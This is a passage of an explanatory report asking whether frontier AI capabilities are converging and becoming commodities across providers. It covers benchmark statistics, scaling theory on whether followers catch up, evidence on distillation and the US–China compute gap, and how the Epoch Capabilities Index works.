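# Are frontier AI capabilities converging and becoming a commodity across providers?

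## What it would mean for AI capability to converge or become a commodity

Frontier models are the AI systems at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. A handful of companies build them, and since 2023 engineers and investors have argued over whether the companies' models are becoming alike. Some go further and call AI capability a commodity, meaning buyers can get it from any of several suppliers at about the same quality and price. Valuations of AI companies depend partly on who is right. Much security policy does too, since withholding a dangerous capability delays access only briefly if a rival sells the same capability a few weeks later.

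In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced models that performed similarly on a simulated cyberattack but differed in who could use them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and had no plans for a general release. It expected a competitor to take six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 sixteen days later in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and began releasing it to paying ChatGPT subscribers the same day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body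 that tests frontier models, soon reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. OpenAI put stricter filters on the public version and gave vetted defenders more permissive access, while Anthropic did not open its most capable models to a wider circle of verified security professionals until October.

### Models, providers and scores

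A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The company that develops a model and offers it to users is its provider. Providers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access, usually by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and alter them. The provider cannot later withdraw the model or filter what people do with it. Any model that does more than chat runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow.

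Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score depends on the model, but also on the scaffold, the number of tokens testers allow and how they mark the answers. For example, Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the filter that picks the final answer out of a model's text, and the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57% on the same outputs. AISI caps each task in its main cyber suite at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that results stay comparable over time, though it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what recent models can do. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only when somebody has run both under the same conditions, which is often not the case for the scores that providers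 publish for their own and their rivals' models.

### Four claims that people run together

The claim that AI models are converging may mean any of four different things: the best models from different providers have reached similar overall levels of capability, they have similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses, followers now take less time to catch up, or the models have become interchangeable products. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

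Commentary tends to conflate convergence with interchangeability. The newsletter essay *There Is No Moat in the Model*, for example, observes that "the major labs are converging" and in the next paragraph describes a world of "increasingly interchangeable" models. In between, it says that one model may lead in coding, another in business writing and another in cost. If that is right, a software company and a publisher should each care which model they use.

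To see the difference between level and profile, suppose testers give two models, A and B, a hundred tasks of each of three kinds.

| Kind of task | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 90 | 60 |
| Contract review | 60 | 90 |
| Data analysis | 75 | 75 |
| Average | 75 | 75 |

The two models have the same average score, but a law firm that replaced B with A would see its failures rise from 10 in 100 to 40. A buyer who sent each kind of task to the better model would average 85, ten points more than with either model alone. If the models were true substitutes, that gain would be zero. The tie also depends on how the average is weighted. If software repair counts twice, A leads by 79 to 71. Even on data analysis, where the scores match, A and B could be failing on different tasks.

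Real scores show the same crossing, even between two programming benchmarks. In the table OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, the model leads Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 13 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, but trails it by almost 6 on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests how well models resolve real problems in software projects.

Lag is also different from level. The gap between two models is the difference in their scores at one date, while the lag is the time the follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. The gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the leader's pace. A follower six points behind a leader that gains one point a month is six months behind. If the leader speeds up to three points a month and the follower drops to nine points behind, the gap has grown by half but the lag has fallen to three months. The models are then diverging in score but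 converging in lag, which is the measure a defender would use to estimate how soon a capability will spread.

### What economists mean by a commodity

Wheat of a given grade is a commodity because millers do not care which farm grew it. In a commodity market, buyers treat rival products as substitutes and can change supplier at little cost, competition holds the price near the cost of supplying one more unit, and no seller keeps a premium for long. If two sellers can each supply an identical good for 10 cents and one charges 15, the other can take every customer by charging 14. The first then has reason to go to 13, and the undercutting stops only at 10, a process economists call Bertrand competition.

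According to Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), competition should push prices down toward cost if large language models are undifferentiated. If the models differ in ways buyers care about, providers can charge more than cost and still keep customers. Fradkin distinguishes vertical differentiation, where all buyers agree which model is better and would choose it at equal prices, from horizontal differentiation, where buyers facing equal prices would choose different models because their needs differ.

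A commodity market requires convergence in level, which removes vertical differences between models. Suppose a firm values a piece of work at $20 when the leading model does it and at $12 when the runner-up does. The leader can then charge up to $8 more before the firm leaves, and rivals cannot compete that premium away until they match the leader's quality. But convergence in level does not remove horizontal differences, like those facing the law firm in the invented example. It also does not remove switching costs, which include scaffolds tuned to one model, staff who know how it behaves, and security reviews that would need repeating. A provider may also decline to sell. In April 2026 an organisation outside Anthropic's list could not have bought Mythos Preview at any price, so rivals had no price to undercut.

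Fradkin's data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where buyers can easily switch between hundreds of models through a single interface. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was heavily used there in early 2025, even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Fradkin leaves the reason open. Buyers may have seen a quality that the benchmark didn't measure, or they may have been responding to brand or to coding tools built around Claude.

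Much of the confusion about whether AI is a commodity comes from not specifying the level of capability. The ability to summarise a memo at the standard of two years ago may be close to a commodity, while the ability to take over a computer network is not. Prices seem to fit this distinction. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices fell quickly and regularly for cheap models but showed no clear trend for flagship ones. Profit is a poor guide to whether something is a commodity, because a seller with lower costs than its competitors can earn a comfortable margin even on a perfect commodity.

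### The claim since 2023

The best-known version of the commodity claim is a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated inside the company in early April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said they disagreed with it. A "moat" is Warren Buffett's metaphor for whatever protects a profitable business from competitors, such as patents, scale or a trusted brand. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) explains the term and names Sernau as the author of the memo.

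Sernau's argument began with the leak of the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in early March. Within weeks, outsiders were adapting it on single graphics cards for a few hundred dollars, using a method that trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Sernau argued that Google's models kept a slight edge in quality, but that the gap was "closing astonishingly quickly", that Google had "no secret sauce", and that people would not pay for a restricted model when free and unrestricted ones were comparable. This last claim is the commercial conclusion, and it infers directly from similar capability that providers cannot charge a premium.

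The evidence for "comparable" was thin. It included a test of Koala, a Berkeley model that cost about $100 to train, in which people preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference in more than half of comparisons. Later that month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the idea more rigorously in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, a form of distillation, and asked about 70 crowd workers to compare the results blind. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned its confident, well-organised style, and raters without expertise or much time did not notice the errors.

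One result of the experiment favours Sernau: an imitator trained on a single narrow kind of question came close to ChatGPT on that kind. A cheap follower could therefore match the leader on one narrow capability without matching it on others, which matters when the capability in question is narrow. The experiment's broad imitation failed with small models from 2023, and Gudibande and colleagues expected stronger base models to close the gap.

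The argument has since moved from Google's strategy to the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The moat is moot*, an essay of 3 December, Nicolas (2026) concedes to critics that a cheap model soon matches any particular model, but argues that the leading companies have released their next one by then. The essay adds that in October buyers on OpenRouter were still paying about six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. On this view, capability repeatedly converges, but the most capable models never become a commodity.

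### How tests produce false ties

The crowd workers in Gudibande's study saw a tie because they were judging the wrong thing. A benchmark that measures the right thing can still mislead if it has too few tasks. The usual statistical test checks for evidence of a difference between two models. If it finds none, the models may be equal or the benchmark may be too small to reveal a difference, and the test result can't show which.

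To support a claim of equality, testers have to turn the question round. They first declare a margin, say two percentage points, and then ask whether the data rule out any difference larger than that. Singh works out what this takes for compressed models, which are copies of a model stored at lower numerical precision so that they run more cheaply. When both models answer the same questions, the number of questions required is about

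n = 6.18 × d / m²

where d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other wrong, and m is the margin. (The constant corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equality and an 80% chance of confirming it when the models really are equal.) In Singh's clearest example two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems. Underneath, 9.1% of the answers had gone from right to wrong between one version and the other, and 8.5% from wrong to right. With d at 17.7%, certifying equality to within two points needs 2,730 problems, nearly three times as many as the test contained. Halving the margin would quadruple the number.

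Two models can also get the same score while getting different questions right. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, and in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Models from different companies, trained on different data, would presumably disagree on more questions than a model and its compressed copy.

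The cyber result from spring 2026 is weaker evidence of a tie than any of these. With ten attempts each, scores of three and two are consistent with anything from a lead of about 25 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to a lead of about 40 for Mythos Preview. By Singh's formula for independent runs, if both models succeeded a quarter of the time, testers would need about 230 attempts by each to show that their success rates were within ten points of each other. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5, but that difference could also be due to chance. The tests support the claim that the models are in the same region, but do not show whether they are equal.

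Saturation produces another kind of false tie. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that level, the paper calls this stagnation, and a better generation of models may produce distinguishable scores again. The paper's index compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the noise in the scores. By that measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The exact count depends on how much noise one assumes, and other reasonable settings move most of the benchmarks into a different saturation band but leave their order much the same.

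OpenAI's launch table includes an example. On GPQA Diamond, a set of about 200 graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 93.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 94.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3%, so GPT-5.5 came last by only one or two questions. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, the same models scored 35.4%, 22.9% and 16.7%. Those percentages are consistent with 17, 11 and 8 problems out of 48, so this comparison is noisy too, but the scores are far enough from the maximum for a difference to show. AISI's own suite also had tasks that were too easy to separate the top models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did so on all but one. Tests can also be too hard to show differences. Before Mythos Preview, every model tied on the simulated corporate attack because none had finished it.

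If a benchmark fairly represents a job and several models complete nearly all of its tasks, the models are equal at that job, and a buyer with no harder work can treat them as equal. Their similar scores do not show that they are equal at work the benchmark doesn't cover.

### Six tests

If AI capability were converging and becoming a commodity, we should see six things. The first three concern convergence, the fourth connects convergence to the market, and the last two concern the market.

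1. Several providers tie on tasks that the best models still often fail, with the same testing conditions for all and enough tasks to rule out a difference of any importance.
2. Leads are short. When one provider moves ahead, a rival draws level within weeks or a few months, and this happens release after release. A single episode such as that of April 2026 is not a pattern.
3. The followers' lag shrinks. A lag that stays the same year after year describes a stable race, however close the runners are.
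4. One model can replace another in real work without loss. A team that swaps the model inside a working product sees no fall in quality and no rise in the time people spend checking and correcting.
5. The premium for the best model disappears. The price that counts is the price of a finished job, since models use different numbers of tokens: OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.5 than for its predecessor while reporting that it needed fewer of them. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found many users still willing to pay extra for quality and concluded that the models were "not yet a commodity".
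6. Buyers switch freely and market shares disperse. This is the hardest sign to interpret. Customers who use several models at once may regard them as interchangeable, or may be sending each kind of work to the model that does it best, as Fradkin believes.

For computer security, the results on timing and replacement matter more than those on price. An attacker needs only one model that is good enough at breaking into networks, and can get it from whichever provider has the weakest controls or by downloading it. This is true even if the leading models aren't interchangeable in law, mathematics and prose. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published before GPT-5.5 came out, said other developers would probably produce similar models. It advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive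 logs, all of which they can do without knowing which company is ahead.

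## Theory and statistics on why rivals catch up or fail to

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even if one company triples its training spending every year and a rival's budget never grows, the gap between their models eventually closes, at least on the measure developers use to train language models. Computing power has diminishing returns, so each extra unit improves a model less than the one before. Meanwhile, better chips and training methods let the rival train a better model on the same budget every year. The "meek" models of the title are those trained on small, fixed budgets.

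### Diminishing returns to compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text, and its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. Loss falls as a power of compute:

L = A × C⁻ᵅ + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. A sets the scale of the removable part, and the exponent α sets how fast that part falls as C grows. C is effective compute, which counts a better training method as if it were extra hardware. Gundlach and colleagues use an exponent of 0.155, which means a developer needs nearly 90 times as much effective compute to halve the removable part of the loss.

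They estimate that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as many calculations each year, and that better algorithms make each calculation worth 2.8 times as much. Everybody benefits from both, so even a developer with a fixed budget almost quadruples its effective compute every year. The leading companies also raise their spending, by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The follower's loss minus the leader's after t years is then

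ΔL = A(sᵗC₀)⁻ᵅ − A((s × i)ᵗC₀)⁻ᵅ

where

- C₀ is the effective compute that both developers start with;
- s is the yearly growth factor they share, from chips and algorithms together (about 3.9);
- i is the yearly growth factor of the leader's spending (about 3.6);
- A and α are the constants from the first formula, while L₀ cancels out.

Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's does so sooner. The difference between them starts at zero and grows as the leader outspends the follower. It then falls because the leader has little loss left to remove, while the follower still has plenty. With these numbers, the difference peaks a little more than three years after the follower's budget was last enough to train a leading model. The timing is sensitive to the exponent, and an older estimate of 0.057 moves the peak to about ten years.

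People who only want to run a model catch up sooner than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the effective model size a user can afford at a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year, so the user can eventually afford to run the best model available. Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models regardless of price. But among models with about seven billion parameters, the gap to the best looked constant or growing.

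The argument assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. Every leading company now also uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and trains on text that other models have written. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for such training, so it may not apply to these companies' current models.

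### Bounded and unbounded measures

Customers want AI for tasks such as reviewing contracts and repairing software, and a small difference in loss could matter a great deal for those tasks or hardly at all. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group at MIT, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that whether the gap closes depends on what one measures. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers vanishes in the long run even though one developer's effective compute grows exponentially faster, and "mighty" if the gap persists.

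Bounded measures are always meek. A benchmark score can't pass 100%, so a leader at 99% has only one point left to gain while the follower keeps improving. A measure with no ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. (The proof also requires the growth to be regular in a technical sense.)

To see where log log comes from, suppose the follower's effective compute grows fourfold a year and the leader's twelvefold. After t years, the logarithms of their compute have risen by t × log 4 and t × log 12, so the difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log 12 / log 4, or 1.79. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference of 0.58. If a measure grows exactly like log log C, the gap between leader and follower therefore approaches a fixed size. Few useful quantities grow that slowly. When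 compute rises from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations, log log C rises by only 0.69.

A single skill can have one measure of each kind. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and one wrong step ruins the task. The model then finishes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task it can finish with some chosen probability q is

n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

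This is a simple version of a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long the task takes a person.

With q at 50%, a model that errs on 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that errs on 0.1% has a horizon of 693. A test of single steps would put these models less than a point apart, at 99% and 99.9%. Now let both cut their error rates by a factor of ten. The gap on single steps shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.09, but the leader's horizon is still ten times as long, and the distance between the horizons has grown from 624 steps to more than 6,200. The error rate can't fall below zero, while the horizon has no ceiling. (The formula also assumes that a model never notices and repairs its own mistakes. Models that do can manage longer tasks than it predicts.)

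Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, while the other wants to hand over the longest task possible. The first will eventually find cheap and expensive models about equally good, but the second will keep preferring the expensive ones. In chess, a cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion, so a bigger computer doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people, though it may still help against another chess program.

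Computer security involves both kinds of measure. Some harms come mostly from crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability or automating a phishing campaign. Fogelson and colleagues expect that many developers with small budgets may eventually cross such thresholds. But the number of targets an attacker can handle may have no ceiling, and success against active defenders depends on how good the defenders are. A long network attack also resembles the n-step task above, so cheap models could match the leading models at single techniques well before matching them at whole operations.

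### A worked example

This example uses an exponent of 0.154, shared progress of 4x a year and extra investment by the leader of 3x a year. If the removable part of the loss starts at 1, then after t years it is 4^(−0.154t) for the follower and 12^(−0.154t) for the leader. When errors are rare, the error rate is roughly proportional to this loss, so the time horizon is roughly inversely proportional to it.

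| Years | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference | Leader's horizon ÷ follower's | Follower's lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 29 | 8.8 |

The difference in loss between the leader and the follower peaks after about three and a half years and returns to its one-year level in the ninth year. The ratio of the leader's horizon to the follower's never falls. If both models started with a horizon of one hour, after ten years the follower's would be about 8.5 hours and the leader's about 46.

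The lag in the last column depends only on compute, so it is the same for every measure. After t years the follower has the effective compute that the leader had after 0.56t years (log 4 / log 12 ≈ 0.56), so its lag grows by a little over five months every year. A follower on a fixed budget would eventually converge with the leader on any bounded measure, such as a benchmark score, even as its lag grows and each new capability takes longer than the last to become cheap.

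In this example the leader's horizon grows by about half each year, but METR has measured real horizons doubling roughly every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues combine that trend with similar growth rates for compute, and assume both developers were level when GPT-4 was released in March 2023. Their constants imply that the leader now completes about 86% of one-hour tasks and the follower about 53%. By early 2033 the follower completes 97% and the leader close to 100%, but the leader's horizon is about 200 times as long as the follower's. They describe these curves as stylised estimates and do not offer them as forecasts.

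### Rivals whose budgets also grow

No leading AI company has a fixed budget, so the follower in the example stands for a university, a small company or a hobbyist. If two well-funded rivals raise their spending at the same rate and one always has k times the other's compute, the same arithmetic gives a constant lag of log k / log 12 years at the example's growth rates. A company with half the leader's compute would be a little over three months behind, and one with a seventh would be about nine months behind.

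The difference in quality would be small too. With an exponent of 0.154, twice the compute makes the horizon only 11% longer. This may be mostly why several companies release similar models within weeks of each other. They have broadly similar resources, and the returns to compute diminish steeply. But if this explanation is right, the lag doesn't shrink, and a company that fell behind in funding would fall behind in capability.

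### What could keep a leader ahead

These calculations assume that progress in chips and algorithms reaches everybody. But companies keep some discoveries secret, and some improvements work only with one company's combination of model, hardware and scaffold. If secrecy held the follower's yearly gain in the worked example to a factor of two and the leader's growth was unchanged, the difference in loss after ten years would be 0.32 instead of 0.10. Fogelson and colleagues point out that bounded measures still converge as long as some progress is shared, but with enough secrecy convergence could take decades.

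In some competitions only rank matters. If a government awards a contract to the highest-scoring model, the leader wins it even if its margin has shrunk to a tenth of a point. The same is true of first place on a public leaderboard. The framework of meek and mighty measures doesn't cover such rewards, because they depend on the rival's performance as well as one's own. Chance reduces the leader's advantage, since a slightly worse model will sometimes win a noisy contest.

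Slow convergence makes the theory hard to test. When two developers start level, the gap on a bounded measure must widen before it narrows, and in the worked example it widens for three and a half years. A widening gap since 2023 would therefore not refute the theory, and a narrowing gap on a nearly saturated benchmark would be only weak evidence that models are converging in the ways people care about. Gundlach and colleagues see the period of wide gaps as a "governance window", when regulators can still focus on a few large companies, and trusted organisations can design safety procedures before similar models become widespread.

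The leaders may also stop pulling away in compute. Their spending can grow exponentially only while revenue grows fast enough to pay for it. If the return on larger models fell too far, the compute gap could shrink, and followers would then catch up on unbounded measures too.

### How much of the lead is "secret sauce"

Sernau's leaked memo of 2023 said that Google had "no secret sauce". Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this idea across the industry with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro came from compute and how much from better methods, using the regression

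ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + r

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute, calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The term δ depends on when the model came out and captures progress shared by the whole field. The term ν depends on who made the model, and is the secret sauce. The remainder, r, is specific to the individual model. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain.

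The estimate of β is 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%. Dividing the other effects by β converts them into equivalent amounts of compute. For example, a model from the first third of the period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the performance of one from the last third.

Mertens and colleagues find that compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. They compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30% to 85%, while training compute rose about 5,000-fold. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90% at the frontier. The extra compute alone would have been enough to produce the whole improvement. Shared progress and OpenAI's own methods added a little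 more, but GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than is typical for OpenAI's models.

Below the frontier, methods matter much more. Among small models, the least efficient developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as the most efficient companies to get the same result. Even within a company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. The compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers over the period, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when smaller developers are included.

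These results support part of Sernau's argument and undercut the rest. Capabilities that were impressive two years ago quickly become cheap, and many developers can reproduce them. But Sernau inferred from the lack of secret sauce that Google had no moat. If compute explains frontier performance, a company with much more compute than anyone else has a moat for as long as it can pay for that compute.

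The 80 to 90% figure, however, applies to models whose compute differs by a factor of thousands. Two leading models released in the same month probably differ far less in compute, so methods could easily decide which is better. In the regression, doubling compute adds about 0.24 to the log-odds. The estimated difference between Microsoft's methods and Google's is 0.78, more than three times as large.

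The regression's estimates are also imprecise for the companies that matter most here. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers are positive, but they are also compatible with no advantage. The compute figures for large closed models are estimates by people outside the companies. When Mertens and colleagues dropped the models that relied on these estimates, the overall pattern held, but this excluded some of the most important frontier models.

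The data also end in March 2025, which is old for this field, and come mainly from one benchmark, although a second analysis using competition mathematics gave similar results, with somewhat larger differences between companies. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had good data on how much compute they use to do this. Adding the ten reasoning models in the data made frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, so compute's share today could be well below 80%.

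### Distillation

Mertens and colleagues list access to a good teacher model as one thing that can make a developer look efficient. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The student benefits from compute that somebody else paid for, but the formula for training compute includes only the compute used to train the student.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals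 to teams short of compute because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then use it in training as often as they like.

A developer with a fixed budget that relies only on shared progress falls further behind in time every year. If it also uses distillation to learn from the leader's latest model, it gains something whenever the leader improves, so its lag could level off. Distillation is less likely to put a developer in the lead, because someone has to build the teacher model first. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. According to Reuters, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Gudibande and colleagues' imitations of ChatGPT had much the same limits in 2023.

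On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The alleged campaigns involved billions of tokens from millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

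Billions of tokens are too few to replace the first stage of training, for which developers of large models use trillions. But they are plenty for the later stages, where the Shanghai team managed with about ten thousand examples. The reported volume could therefore have had a large effect on particular skills, but doesn't show that it did.

US Commerce Department officials had already raised the issue with Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. In April, China's embassy had called a similar White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Distillation is also common outside China and is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their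 models' outputs to build competing models.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. The same US official said Washington believes it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took a position similar to the official's in a joint report of 20 November, which attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distilled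 models do well on benchmarks but worse on unfamiliar work, the true gap is wider than the gap in benchmark scores.

A clean test of how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs, then compare the two versions on tasks neither had seen. They could run this test but have little reason to publish the result. The evidence that distillation happens on a large scale is much stronger than the evidence that it is the main cause of catching up.

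### Unequal compute

If compute drives the frontier, Chinese developers have a serious handicap. American export controls limit their access to the best chips, and China's own chips are slower and scarcer. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, compare one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

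Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite images. The number and size of the cooling units show how much heat the buildings can remove, and so how much power the computers can draw. Huawei's chip sales over time suggest which chips are there. Cottier and Bye conclude that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B are running. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, an American site. The gap has since widened. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a database entry updated on 27 November, puts the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about 18 times Horinger's central estimate.

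Comparing single sites can mislead in both directions. Colossus 2's owner shares it with Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection, so no one developer has all of it. Horinger is only one of several large Chinese sites, and Cottier and Bye think two others may match or slightly exceed it. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, around twelve times what Horinger provides.

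In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay of 12 November, Dan Wang says that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. The gap in domestic chip production is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. Epoch AI, in the longer report behind that article, doesn't expect the gap to close this decade, because Nvidia is improving its chips in the same ways as Huawei and can use manufacturing processes that Huawei can't.

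The formula for rivals whose budgets grow together can roughly convert such ratios into lags. If Chinese developers always had a seventh of the leaders' compute and matched them in everything else, they would be about nine months behind. With one fourteenth, the ratio for Horinger and Colossus 2, they would be nearly 13 months behind, and with one twenty-fifth, less than 16. Even a very large shortage of compute therefore means a delay of months, provided the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If it grows more slowly, the lag lengthens every year.

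Wang puts the actual American lead at six to nine months, somewhat shorter than most of these figures. Distillation could explain the difference by making up for some of the missing compute, but so could more efficient training, rented chips, or a decision to put more of the available compute into training and less into serving customers. The inputs are too rough to distinguish between these explanations.

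In November, Washington and American AI companies acted against smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad and distillation, as Parekh (2026) recounts in the newsletter essay *AI*. If Chinese AI falls further behind over the next year, it will be hard to tell which of the three measures mattered most.

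## General capability scores and head-to-head rankings

The leading models usually saturate a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single benchmark can show how the gap between companies has changed since 2023. Two rankings cover most of that period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, and Arena is a website that rates models by visitors' votes on their anonymous answers. The leading companies' models are close together on both rankings but much further apart on some harder tests from late 2026.

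### How the ECI works

Epoch AI assumes that each model has one level of general capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score climbs as capability rises. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best match the scores on more than 50 benchmarks. Because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, Epoch AI can place two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

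Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2, and their difficulties are 140 and 165. Models with capabilities of 160 and 165 would score 98.2% and 99.3% on the easier benchmark, but 27% and 50% on the harder one. The difference on the index is five points in both cases. The index has no maximum, so a gap on it doesn't have to close the way a gap on a bounded measure does. But it can show a difference between two models only if some of its benchmarks are hard enough to separate them.

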